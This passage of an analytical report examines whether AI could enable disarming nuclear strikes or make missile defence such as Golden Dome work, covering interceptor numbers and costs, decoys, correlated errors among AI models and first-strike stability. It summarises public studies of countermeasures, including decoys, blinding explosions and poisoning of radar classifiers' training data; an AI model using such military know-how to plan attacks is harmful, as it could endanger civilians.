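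The attacker could require a second, independent sensor with the same error rates to confirm each target. This would reduce the false alarms from 1,000 to about 10. But a launcher would escape if either sensor missed it, so the chance of finding all 100 would fall from 37 per cent to 13 per cent. Alternatively, the attacker could accept a target if either sensor reported it. This would give a 99 per cent chance of finding every launcher, but the attacker would face about 2,000 false alarms.

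A missed launcher might fire one missile, and a missed submarine might fire all of its missiles, so an attacker would probably accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss. But Loss thinks that a leader who already expected a nuclear attack might settle for destroying most of the rival's weapons.

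## Whether AI can make missile interception work

If a disarming strike misses a few launchers or a single submarine, the attacker has to stop the surviving missiles in flight. That takes six steps: detecting the launch, tracking the missile, telling the warhead from the objects around it, assigning an interceptor, hitting the target and confirming the hit. AI could make tracking and assignment much faster, but it can do little about the short time a rocket burns, the number of interceptors that must be within reach, or decoys that look like warheads to every sensor.

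The most thorough public study of these limits is the American Physical Society's. Ten scientists and engineers asked whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile, or ten launched less than a minute apart, at any time in the next 15 years. They modelled the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170. They left out Russia and China, as well as missiles with multiple or manoeuvring warheads, so their problem was much easier than disarming a major power. They still concluded that American defences have little capability against such an attack and will probably have little for the next 15 years. They mention machine learning once, as a possible source of "as-yet-unquantified improvements" in the time available to fire.

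### Detecting and tracking the missile

Infrared satellites can detect a rocket's exhaust, but clouds may hide it until the rocket climbs to about 7 kilometres. A liquid-fuelled missile takes roughly 45 seconds to reach that height, and a solid-fuelled one takes roughly 30. Better software can't recover a signal that clouds have blocked, though more sensitive satellites might detect the exhaust sooner.

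The defence then needs another 15 to 20 seconds to work out roughly where the missile is going. AI could help by predicting the path from fewer measurements. But a missile can start towards Boston and then veer towards Alaska, and an algorithm can't measure that turn before it begins.

The American Physical Society estimates that an interceptor can leave 65 seconds after the launch of a Hwasong-15, or 45 seconds after the launch of a Hwasong-18. To protect the whole continental United States, it must hit the Hwasong-15 within about 260 seconds of the missile's launch and the Hwasong-18 within 145. That leaves the interceptor 195 seconds to reach the Hwasong-15 and 100 to reach the Hwasong-18. If AI eliminated the tracking time, it would have 215 and 115 seconds.

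Interceptors on ships or drones would have to chase the missile from behind, because they would need to stay 100 to 200 kilometres off the North Korean coast to be safe while the missile flew inland over China. Even an interceptor that reached 5 kilometres a second, fired at the earliest possible moment, could not catch a Hwasong-18 launched from northern North Korea in time to save Boston. An extra 30 seconds adds about 135 kilometres to an interceptor's reach, so AI that saved 15 seconds would add roughly 70. North Korea could cancel most of that gain with a missile that burned out 15 seconds sooner.

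### Telling warheads from decoys

After the missile's engines stop, the defence has 20 to 30 minutes, but it has to find the warhead among debris and penetration aids. The part of an American interceptor that collides with the target, called the kill vehicle, first detects these objects as points of light about a minute before impact and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds. Ground radars can track the objects for longer, but the one with the highest resolution can cover only a small patch of sky at a time.

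An attacker can release balloons of metal-coated plastic that look like warheads to radar and to infrared and ordinary cameras. It can also put the warhead inside a balloon and release empty balloons beside it, or make every object look different so that none stands out. The American Physical Society group thinks a state could test some of these tricks well enough indoors, where a rival couldn't watch. The rival would then have no recordings of those tests to train an algorithm on.

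AI could still help if the objects differ. A balloon with a warhead inside is much heavier than an empty one, so it may cool or wobble differently. In 2012 a panel of the US National Academies recommended watching the objects for long periods with several kinds of radar and camera and combining the results. Machine learning is well suited to this task, but the present American system has only a limited ability to make and combine such observations. The attacker can also change the objects' coatings, temperatures and motion to hide the differences, and if no detectable difference remains, software can pick out the warhead no better than chance.

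Suppose a missile releases 20 balloons, one of which holds the warhead. The United States plans to fire four or five interceptors at each possible warhead, so it would need 80 to 100, but it has only 44. Even if AI could rule out half of the balloons with certainty, a single missile would use about the whole stock. For the 44 interceptors to deal with five such missiles, AI would have to narrow each set of 20 balloons down to two.

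A rival could also blind the sensors by exploding a nuclear weapon in space. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and radars would struggle to track anything behind it. In American research from 1963, much weaker disturbances caused average tracking errors of 4 kilometres, whereas a kill vehicle is 1.4 metres long and has to collide with its target.

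The atmosphere separates light decoys from warheads only in about the last ten seconds of flight. An interceptor that waits for this can protect a command post or one city, but not the whole population. This suits one of Golden Dome's first aims, which is to stop an attack meant to kill the country's leaders (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026).

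### Assigning interceptors, hitting and confirming

AI can probably help most with assignment. The command system has to decide which interceptor takes which missile, which targets to leave for a later layer and which alarms to ignore. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but think people underrate this problem. They expect there to be no time for a human to decide on each shot.

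General Guetlein, the programme's director, seems to agree. In a September 2026 speech reported by Gopalaswamy and Dant, he said that command could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and would move towards "more and more automation" as the threat accelerated. The programme's first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). American forces abroad might later use the same command system, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control*.

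Little else about it is public. Novelly (2026), in *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, reports that the Pentagon forbade officials in 2025 to talk about Golden Dome. Stein and colleagues can't tell whether the new software would let interceptors leave sooner, the improvement that would matter most for an interceptor in orbit. Even good software can only choose among interceptors close enough to reach the target.

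Hitting a missile while its engines burn is partly an information problem. The kill vehicle has to find a dim rocket body next to a very bright exhaust while the rocket accelerates past about 6 kilometres a second. Image recognition might help, though nobody has yet demonstrated a solution. But the kill vehicle also needs enough fuel to change its own speed by at least 2.5 kilometres a second as the target moves.

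Fuel accounts for much of an interceptor's weight. Stein and colleagues use a method by the physicist David Wright, in which the kill vehicle weighs 30 kilograms without its fuel and tanks. Raising the speed at which a satellite can launch it from 4 to 8 kilometres a second increases the satellite's weight from about 715 to about 5,420 kilograms. AI might design lighter electronics, but electronics are a small part of the total weight. Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor, has proposed interceptors of only 40 to 80 kilograms, which Wright considers far too light.

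If the defence could confirm each hit, it could save interceptors by firing one at a time. Suppose each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, independently of the others. Firing five together gives a 97 per cent chance of at least one hit. Firing up to five one at a time, stopping after a hit, gives the same chance but uses about two on average.

The defence would have to know which shots had missed, and American sensors may not be able to detect this. The United States has put 22 small sensor packages on commercial satellites to detect the flash of a collision. Each package contains three single-pixel detectors, far too few to form an image. AI could learn to interpret the flashes better, but the sensors were not designed to show whether an interceptor had hit a warhead or a decoy. Even with that information, the defence would usually have no time for a second shot in the boost phase.

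### How many interceptors have to be in orbit

Interceptors in space don't need a safe position near North Korea, and they can hit a missile during its boost phase, before it releases its decoys. But satellites in low orbit move constantly, so a defender needs a great many interceptors to keep one within reach of every launch site. The table gives the American Physical Society's estimates, which assume one interceptor for each missile, no failures and no attempt to defend Alaska or the northernmost cities.

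| North Korean attack | Interceptors if the system fires automatically | Interceptors if people have 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Giving a person half a minute to decide requires 20,000 more interceptors to defend against ten solid-fuelled missiles. This gives the owner a strong financial reason to let software decide. A mistake could be very serious, though, because many of these interceptions would take place over China, and parts of the interceptors would fall there or in Russia.

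Stein and colleagues reach similarly large numbers with a different model, which two supporters of space-based interceptors, Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, published in 1990. It divides the area that the satellites pass over by the area that one interceptor can cover, then multiplies by the number of missiles. In symbols, the number of interceptors is

*N* = *n* × 4*R*² sin *L* / (*vt* + *r*)²,

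where *n* is the number of missiles launched together, *R* is the Earth's radius and *L* is the highest latitude the defence must cover. The interceptor's speed is *v*, the time it has to fly is *t*, and *r* is the radius of the launch area. Doubling the flight time cuts the number needed to about a quarter, so every second matters.

AI could shorten the delay before an interceptor can launch. The table shows the effect of this delay for interceptors that fly at 4 kilometres a second. The North Korean missiles are hypothetical and burn for 100 seconds, while the Chinese missiles burn for about 190. The bottom row applies the same formula to a perfect system that fires the moment the missile launches.

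| Time from launch until the interceptor leaves | Four North Korean missiles | 110 missiles from one Chinese silo field |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 9,141 | 33,007 |
| 30 seconds | 5,646 | 27,319 |
| 15 seconds | 3,830 | 22,985 |
| None | about 2,800 | about 19,600 |

Cutting the delay from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of interceptors the defender needs by 58 per cent in the North Korean case and 30 per cent in the Chinese one. But Stein and colleagues say that reaching 15 seconds would require a breakthrough in sensing and a highly automated command system. They also assume that interceptors reach full speed instantly, so the defender would probably need more interceptors than they calculate.

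China could undo the benefit by building missiles that burn faster. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a solid-fuelled missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were about 5 per cent heavier. With a 30-second delay, the formula gives about 130,000 interceptors against such missiles, instead of 27,319 against the present ones. Perfect AI would reduce the number needed against the present missiles by about 7,700, far less than the increase of about 100,000 that faster missiles would require. Replacing the missiles would take years, but so would building the constellation, and a rival could observe its construction.

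Stein and colleagues find one case that seems to need far fewer interceptors. About 2,650 could cover a field of 34 large Russian Sarmat missiles, because the engines on those missiles burn for longer. But this figure depends on the interceptors having an extra 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time most of the warheads may have separated. Russia has also tested a missile whose warheads each have their own small engine, so a hit late in the flight would stop only one warhead.

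### What the budget office priced, and Guetlein's objection

Trump's order calls for interceptors in orbit that can hit missiles in the boost phase, along with defences on land and at sea. The Pentagon has not released the final design, so the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates the cost of a system the office designed itself, with one layer of interceptors in space and three on the surface. Each layer could keep working if it lost contact with national command. The estimate for the whole system is about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, in 2026 dollars.

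The space layer accounts for $743 billion of this, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, which quotes the budget office. The layer's 7,800 satellites, meant to engage ten missiles at once, would cost $22 million each on average. If each missile needed two shots, 20 satellites, or one in 390, would have to be close enough at any moment. Including replacements, the government would need roughly 30,000 satellites over two decades. Engaging a missile doesn't guarantee destroying it. Defense One reports that without the space layer, the system would cost $448 billion but would not meet the order's demands.

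General Guetlein says the budget office's estimate rests on bad data. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes his complaint that outside groups "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out". His own figure is $185 billion, which the budget office thinks may cover a shorter period and leave out money from other parts of the defence budget. Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at CSIS, also questions the office's assumptions about the number and type of interceptors, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the office doesn't know what Golden Dome will cost and, "to their credit, they say so".

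Guetlein's objection is strongest on the price of each satellite. Stein and colleagues assume that an interceptor costs $1.3 million, based on the lowest estimates from the 1990s, and that launching it costs about $3 million. The total, about $4.3 million, is a fifth of the budget office's figure. They chose the low price to be generous to the defender and don't expect anyone to achieve it. The kill vehicle on an existing American ground-based interceptor cost about $60 million in today's money, although the Pentagon bought few of them.

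The objection is weaker on the number of satellites, which depends mostly on orbits and burn times. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* notes that Todd Harrison, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, reached broadly similar numbers. The budget office may even have underestimated the number needed, because Stein and colleagues infer from its results that it assumed a delay of only about 15 seconds before firing. Guetlein could answer the critics by publishing the intended number of satellites and the attack they are meant to stop, but that would also help a rival plan around them.

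Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, accept that the programme has narrowed its first goals to stopping attacks on American leaders and attacks by smaller nuclear states, but they think a useful defence would still have to be large. North Korea might soon be able to launch 20 missiles, and one Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads in an unauthorized attack. These figures come from Soofer's paper in favour of missile defence, so the two sides agree on how big a "limited" attack could be. However, Lamb and Grego led the American Physical Society study, so their agreement with it adds little independent support.

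### Which conclusions would survive much cheaper production

Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper. If everything bought for the budget office's system fell in price by that much, while launch and operating costs stayed the same, the system would cost roughly $300 billion over 20 years, or about $15 billion a year. The United States has recently spent $10 billion or more a year on missile defence. The claim that Golden Dome is financially infeasible would then be wrong, at least for a system that engages ten missiles.

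Stein and colleagues' interceptor price is already lower than Pimpale's forecast implies, at about a sixteenth of what the budget office allows for a satellite before launch. Even so, they find that covering the 110 Chinese silos would cost $118 billion at first and $24 billion a year afterwards. Most of that is for launches. At today's prices and payloads, it would take about 1,100 launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 to put the constellation in orbit. If launch prices fell to the $500 a kilogram that the budget office expects from newer rockets, the initial cost would be about $45 billion, which the United States could afford.

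China could still add missiles more cheaply than the United States could add interceptors. At the $45 billion price, each additional missile in the silo field would require about 250 more satellites, costing around $410 million. The American Physical Society group estimates that a missile costs about $20 million, so the United States would spend about 20 times as much as China. That is far better than the ratio of about 1,000 to 1 the group estimated for North Korea, but the United States would still lose a spending competition against an intact arsenal.

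If a disarming strike had first destroyed nine in ten of China's silos, each additional surviving missile would cost China $200 million, and the defender would spend only about twice as much as China, plus the cost of the strike. If China switched to missiles that burned for 100 seconds, the defender would spend about ten times as much as China. Cheap production therefore supports Pimpale's argument about ragged retaliation fairly well, but only while the victim keeps its slower-burning missiles.

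The timing of the retaliation could matter as much as its size. Other satellites move into the gaps left by used interceptors within about 200 seconds. If surviving crews launched their missiles further apart than those 200 seconds, the defence could treat each one as a separate attack. By the American Physical Society's estimates, it would then need 1,600 interceptors to stop missiles like the Hwasong-18, instead of the 16,000 needed to stop ten launched at once. An attack on a rival's communications might spread out its launches in this way, but a submarine's crew can fire many missiles in quick succession without coordinating with anyone else.

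Making interceptors more cheaply and in greater numbers does little to overcome decoys. Today's ground-based interceptors cost about $70 million each. Even if they cost $7 million, firing four at each of 20 decoy balloons would cost $560 million, to stop one missile worth $20 million. The attacker could then add more balloons. AI could help to invent better sensors, which might change this.

Satellites would also remain easy targets. If interceptor satellites became ten times cheaper while the missiles that can destroy them did not, the attacker's 40-to-1 cost advantage from the 1990 study would shrink to 4 to 1. The Atlantic Council notes that planners have not yet decided how to defend the interceptors.

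Cheaper systems may also be less reliable. The American Physical Society group warns that commercial space companies often accept more failures in return for lower costs, which a missile defence might not be able to tolerate. An internet company can replace a faulty satellite the following month, but a missile defence has only a few minutes to respond. Its spare satellites may also have the same fault if they all share the same cheap part.

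## Why one shared failure differs from many separate misses

When an interceptor misses because of a fault that only it has, the defence can fire another. Firing another doesn't help if every interceptor has the same faulty part, or if they are all flying towards the same decoy. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) combines both kinds of failure in one formula, which shows how much the defence can gain by buying more interceptors.

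### The limit on extra interceptors

Let *k* be the single-shot kill probability and *n* the number of interceptors fired at one warhead. The chance of destroying the warhead is

*K* = *P*(track) × [1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ].

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one shot hits, given a good track. *P*(track) is the chance that nothing spoils all the shots at once. The sensors must find the warhead and follow it accurately, the software must not mistake it for a decoy, and the command system must pass its position to the interceptors. Extra shots push the part in brackets towards 1, but *K* cannot exceed *P*(track).

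A defence that deals with each of *W* incoming warheads independently stops them all with probability *K*ᵂ. For an 80 per cent chance of stopping ten, *K* has to be 0.978. *P*(track) must therefore be at least 0.978, however many interceptors the defence fires. The table gives the chance of stopping all ten when *k* is 0.8, roughly the value American designers hoped for at the time.

| Interceptors per warhead | *P*(track) = 0.95 | *P*(track) = 0.99 |
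|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 59% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 60% | 90% |

If the defence has a 99 per cent chance of tracking a warhead, 20 interceptors are as effective as an unlimited number would be at 95 per cent. Wilkening considers four per warhead a reasonable limit anyway, partly because a later interceptor may home in on an earlier one instead of the warhead.

A small improvement in tracking and discrimination can be worth more than a large number of interceptors, which is a good reason to use AI for these tasks. In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for AI software that would combine radar, video, satellite images and intelligence reports into one picture of missile threats within five seconds. The Pentagon complained that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile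 threats*). But if every interceptor relies on the same picture, an error in it could make them all miss.

American interceptors have already had shared faults that had nothing to do with AI. *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (Grego, 2014) describes two. In one type of kill vehicle, vibration from the thrusters upset the guidance unit. The first test of that vehicle failed because of a missing wire, so engineers found the design fault only when they repeated the test. The other fault, a battery problem, affected every interceptor in the force and appeared only when a test put more stress on the equipment than earlier tests had.

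### Two defences with the same average

*K*ᵂ still treats each warhead as a separate problem, but a software error or a jammed radar could spoil the tracks of all the warheads in an attack. To allow for this, let *c* be the chance that one fault disables the whole defence. The chance of stopping every warhead is then

(1 − *c*) × *K*ᵂ.

A defence is fragile in this sense if *c* is small in the conditions its owner tests but much larger in a war, especially against an enemy who knows how to cause the fault.

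Two hypothetical systems illustrate the difference. System A has a 10 per cent chance of missing each warhead, independently of the others. System B has a 10 per cent chance of failing completely and otherwise stops every warhead. Against ten warheads, each system lets one through on average.

| Warheads that get through | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 90% |
| One or two | 58% | 0% |
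| Three to nine | 7% | 0% |
| All ten | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

Which system is better depends on how many losses the defender can accept. If even one warhead hitting a city would be intolerable, System B is much better, because it prevents that nine times in ten. A government that thinks its country could recover from losing one or two cities, but not ten, should prefer System A. So should one that is protecting missile silos and only needs most of them to survive.

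B also looks better in tests. If its fault appears only in conditions that nobody has tried, B passes every test while A fails one in ten. Even if the fault appears at random, a test with ten targets at once would produce at least one miss 65 per cent of the time for A and only 10 per cent of the time for B. A short run of successes would therefore be weak evidence that B had no such fault.

The comparison changes if an enemy can reliably trigger B's fault, because all ten warheads will then get through whenever it attacks. A has no shared fault to trigger, so the enemy would have to find ways to make A miss more often.

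The enemy's trick can make B worse than A even if it isn't certain to work. If it works with probability *s*, B stops all ten warheads with probability 0.9 × (1 − *s*), which is lower than A's 35 per cent once *s* is above 61 per cent. On average, 1 + 9*s* warheads get through B, compared with 1 through A, so by that measure B is worse if the trick has any chance of working.

### Why AI errors tend to coincide

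A defence that uses the same program everywhere will make the same mistake everywhere. Recent experiments with general-purpose AI models suggest that some obvious remedies, such as running a model again or using a different one, help less than one might expect.

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, three times each on the same 300 images. The models had to follow a path through each image and answer with a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both got an image wrong, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the model, even though many wrong sequences were possible. A second look by the same model is therefore far from an independent check.

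Different models are only somewhat more independent. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models from eight families on about 37,600 questions about images. Their errors overlapped so much that the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters. On 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of the questions, the best model had the right answer but the others outvoted it.

A standard formula shows how quickly the benefit runs out. If the errors of *N* models have an average correlation of *ρ*, the group is worth

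*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same language model that were forecasting events, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 forecasters. An unlimited number would be worth about 1.5. Correlation limits the value of extra copies in much the same way as *P*(track) limits the value of extra interceptors.

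Using more accurate models may not prevent shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree with each other more often when they are wrong, as do models from the same company. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found correlated errors among models that shared algorithms, training data or a foundation model (a large general-purpose network that developers adapt to particular tasks). For this reason, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes judging a group of models by both the accuracy of each one and the chance that they all fail on the same input.

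AI-written software can also have shared faults, even if no AI runs inside the weapon. In a well-known 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 initial checks, then ran each on the same million random inputs.

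At least two programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the failures came from drawing a circle through three points instead of finding the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages.

None of these experiments involved a real weapon, and the correlations in a military system could be higher or lower. But the cause of the overlap would often be present. Teams building separate warhead classifiers might all have to train them on recordings from the same few missile tests.

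### Radar and infrared models in unfamiliar conditions

A model can also make the same error on many targets because they all appear in conditions absent from its training data. The closest public evidence for the hunt for mobile launchers comes from radar images. Networks identify the ten types of military vehicle in MSTAR, a widely used set of such images, with about 99 per cent accuracy. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicles in both the training and the test images. A network trained on what remained still named the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, because it had learned to recognize the ground around each vehicle.

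Shaya then used a newer collection of 40 types of civilian vehicle, training a network on images from two simple scenes and testing it on three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 96.8 per cent on new images of the familiar scenes and 22.8 per cent on the unfamiliar scenes. Hiding everything except the vehicle, in both training and testing, raised accuracy on the unfamiliar scenes to 30.8 per cent. The background had therefore misled the network, but it explained only a small part of the drop. Another likely cause is that a vehicle's own radar image changes with its surroundings, even from the same angle. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the collection, reported this effect.

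A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, reaching 16.8 per cent in the new scenes. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), which describes a successor, states that its robustness to changes of sensor, resolution or viewing geometry has not yet been established.

These results are worrying for a state planning a disarming strike. Most of its pictures of a rival's launchers would probably show them at bases, in parades or on exercises, but in a war it would have to recognize them in forests and under bridges. If the software had learned to recognize the bases rather than the launchers, it might miss nearly all the launchers that had left their bases.

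The rival also controls much of what the searcher sees in peacetime, and could use that control to corrupt the training data. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) tested a version of this attack on the MSTAR images. The experimenters added a faint pattern to the ground around each type of vehicle, leaving the vehicle unchanged. A person would hardly notice the pattern, but a network could learn to identify vehicles by it and then do badly on images without it.

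Infrared models can fail just as abruptly. In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to find pedestrians in infrared images and then degraded the images in 14 ways. On a scale from 0 to 100, the detector scored 93.7 on the original images and 56.4 on average on the degraded ones. But it scored 92 on images with an elastic distortion, 13 on images with artificial snow and 0 on images with very low contrast. Blending the detector with the general-purpose model it came from raised the average to about 75, but the low-contrast score rose only to between 11 and 14. In a second set of images with much milder degradation, low contrast did little harm.

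An enemy can also design inputs to fool a model, often with changes too small for a person to notice. According to *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026), some attacks on radar classifiers exploit the physics of how radar forms an image. Developers can harden a model by including deceptive images in its training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 hardened models and found that hardening usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary images.

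For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the hardened models averaged 73.1 per cent accuracy on ordinary images and 46.7 per cent under attack. The best ordinary model scored 91 per cent on ordinary images, though part of that gap is due to better design. Compared with ordinary models of the same design, hardening lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 8.5 percentage points. Hardening therefore makes a model more like System A, with more everyday mistakes but less risk of collapse. An owner who compared only the ordinary test scores would choose the more fragile model. *ARMOR* (2026) adds that hardening often requires a larger network, which could be a problem on an interceptor with a small computer and only seconds to act.

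The evidence applies less well to interception in space. There are no trees or buildings behind a warhead, and for most of its approach an interceptor sees only points of light, so it could not make the same mistake about the background. It could still learn to rely on something peculiar to test flights, such as the way American target missiles release their decoys. The infrared experiment also used pedestrians and artificial damage, and military developers have better sensors and secret data. The evidence shows that a model can score above 90 per cent in one set of conditions and be nearly useless in another, but it does not give a failure rate for a real weapon.

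### How far failures can be made independent

Independent layers are the most powerful remedy in theory. If two layers each stop 97 per cent of warheads and fail independently, together they stop about 99.9 per cent. Wilkening calculates that they would have about a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 100 warheads in an attack. That chance would fall to 33 per cent if, for each warhead, there were also a 1 per cent chance of an error that defeated both layers. In a similar example with 100 warheads, Wilkening found that shared errors had to stay below about 0.1 per cent, and noted that there are few ways to check this in realistic wartime conditions.

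Using several different programs and taking a majority vote is cheaper. When Ron and colleagues combined their AI-written programs in threes, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but not the geometry mistake when two of the three programs shared it. Random inputs would rarely trigger that mistake, but an enemy who knew about it could choose inputs that do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes another experiment, in which a vote among five AI-written programs gave less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

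Gopalaswamy and Dant warn that Golden Dome will have a single point of failure if one company supplies the command software that assigns interceptors to targets. They want open interfaces and a neutral company to connect the parts. This would make bad software easier to replace, but during an attack every interceptor might still depend on whichever version was running.

Combining different kinds of sensor is Pimpale's answer to decoys on land and at sea, and it also helps in missile defence, as Wilkening (2004) argues for infrared and radar. However, the software that interprets the sensor data may have more in common than the sensors do. Medeiros and colleagues started with a detector trained on colour photographs because large collections of infrared images are scarce, and Shaya's main radar network also began as a network for photographs. If a radar classifier and an infrared one start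 from the same network, they might inherit some of the same weaknesses, though neither experiment tested this.

People are a more independent check than another copy of the software. *LAION-C* (2025) compared the mistakes of people and vision models on distorted images, using a scale where 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than by chance and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images. Scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Repeated runs of the same model in the path-following experiment scored between 0.64 and 0.96 on the same scale, although the tasks were different.

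A human check is practical for a planned strike because analysts could spend days examining suspected launchers. Missile defence leaves much less time, and giving people even 30 seconds to decide can require thousands of extra interceptors. Operators' judgement is also less independent of the software if they see only the tracks it produces, without the raw data.

A system could also have a fallback mode, in which it detects unfamiliar conditions and hands over to a simpler method or to a person. But software does not always give a warning. In one of Shaya's experiments, a network was trained on 30 types of vehicle viewed from the angle used in the test, and on ten other types viewed only from an angle 45 degrees away. It identified the ten correctly 9 per cent of the time, and misclassified them as one of the other 30 in almost 90 per cent of cases.

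Shaya proposes referring an image to an analyst whenever the nearest training images of a candidate vehicle were taken from a very different angle. This rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on the network detecting its own errors. But although a radar operator always knows the angle, there may be no measurement that reveals a new kind of decoy. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) describes it as unrealistic to expect a single threshold to separate familiar inputs perfectly from unfamiliar ones.

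A fallback mode is also more useful for some countermeasures than for others. A state planning a disarming strike can call it off if the software reports that it cannot identify the targets. If missile defence software reports the same problem during an attack, the defence still has to stop the warheads, and its simpler fallback method may not be good enough. An enemy might even trigger the fallback deliberately because it already knows how to beat the simpler method.

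## How a reliability gap changes the incentive to strike first

In a crisis, each government must guess how well both sides' defences would work. A wrong guess can make attacking look safer, or waiting look more dangerous, than it is. In the 1980s, analysts at RAND developed a way to measure these pressures. In a simple example, their method suggests that the temptation to strike first depends more on how many weapons would survive an attack than on which side has the better defence.

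### The cost of going first and the cost of going second

In his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, Glenn Kent argues that a leader who expects a war would compare striking first with striking second. Kent, an Air Force general who later worked at RAND, thought Cold War planners made the wrong comparison for a crisis because they usually compared the results of attacking with those of doing nothing.

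Kent and a colleague, David Thaler, gave each outcome a cost:

*C* = *D*(own) + 0.3 × [1 − *D*(rival)]

*D*(own) is the share of what a state values, such as its people and industry, that the war destroys, and *D*(rival) is the same share for its rival. The weight of 0.3 reflects Kent's assumption that leaders care more about limiting damage to their own country than about damaging the enemy's. If a war destroys 70 per cent on each side, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

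Let *C*₁ be a state's cost if it strikes first and *C*₂ its cost if it goes second. The first-strike stability index for states A and B is

(*C*₁/*C*₂ for A) × (*C*₁/*C*₂ for B).

The index is 1 if neither side can reduce its cost by striking first, because both ratios are then 1, and 0 if either side could escape all cost by striking first. *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan, 2001) uses the same index but lets the user choose the weight.

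Kent treats the expected cost of waiting as *C*₂ multiplied by the chance that the rival will attack. Striking first therefore has a lower expected cost than waiting once that chance exceeds *C*₁/*C*₂, which can be called the break-even chance. With a ratio of 0.2, a leader who cared only about this cost would attack on seeing more than a 20 per cent chance of being attacked.

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that cutting American and Soviet weapons without better protecting the rest would do little for stability and might reduce it.

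### Why middling defences scored worst

In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded that first-strike stability was robust at the time and that nationwide missile defences would generally erode it. They thought a thin defence against accidental or unauthorized launches and attacks by other countries might be an exception, but the first stage of the planned American system seemed too large to qualify.

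Middling defences caused the most trouble because they would be too weak to stop a full attack but could stop much of what remained after a first strike. Kent's map of the index had a "sinkhole" where American defences could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and Soviet defences about 2,000 to 5,000. Kent recalls that a senior official in the American missile defence programme pointed near the middle of the map and said that was where they wanted to be.

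The index was high when both sides had very strong defences, and also when only one did. In the one-sided case, the undefended state would suffer terribly whether it struck first or second, so it had little reason to strike first. A high index therefore doesn't mean that both sides are safe.

Kent's memoir describes a case where each side's defence can stop 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union attacks first, 1,200 of the 5,000 warheads it aims at American silos get through. The United States then has 3,800 warheads left, and the Soviet defence stops them all. If the United States attacks first, the Soviet defence stops all 1,500 warheads aimed at Soviet silos, and 3,200 Soviet warheads get through in retaliation. Kent calls the Soviet position conditional survival, because the country survives only if it strikes first.

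This result requires the defence to work exactly as planned. If the Soviet defence stopped only 90 per cent of the warheads it was meant to stop, 380 would land. A leader who trusted the planned figure would attack, though they might not if they knew about the shortfall.

In *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival* (1986), Kent and DeValk thought the superpowers could move safely to strong defences if those defences were very hard to destroy. They thought a stable transition was less likely if the defences were vulnerable, or if both sides kept adding weapons that could destroy silos without protecting their own forces. This supports Nitze's demand that a defence be able to survive an attack.

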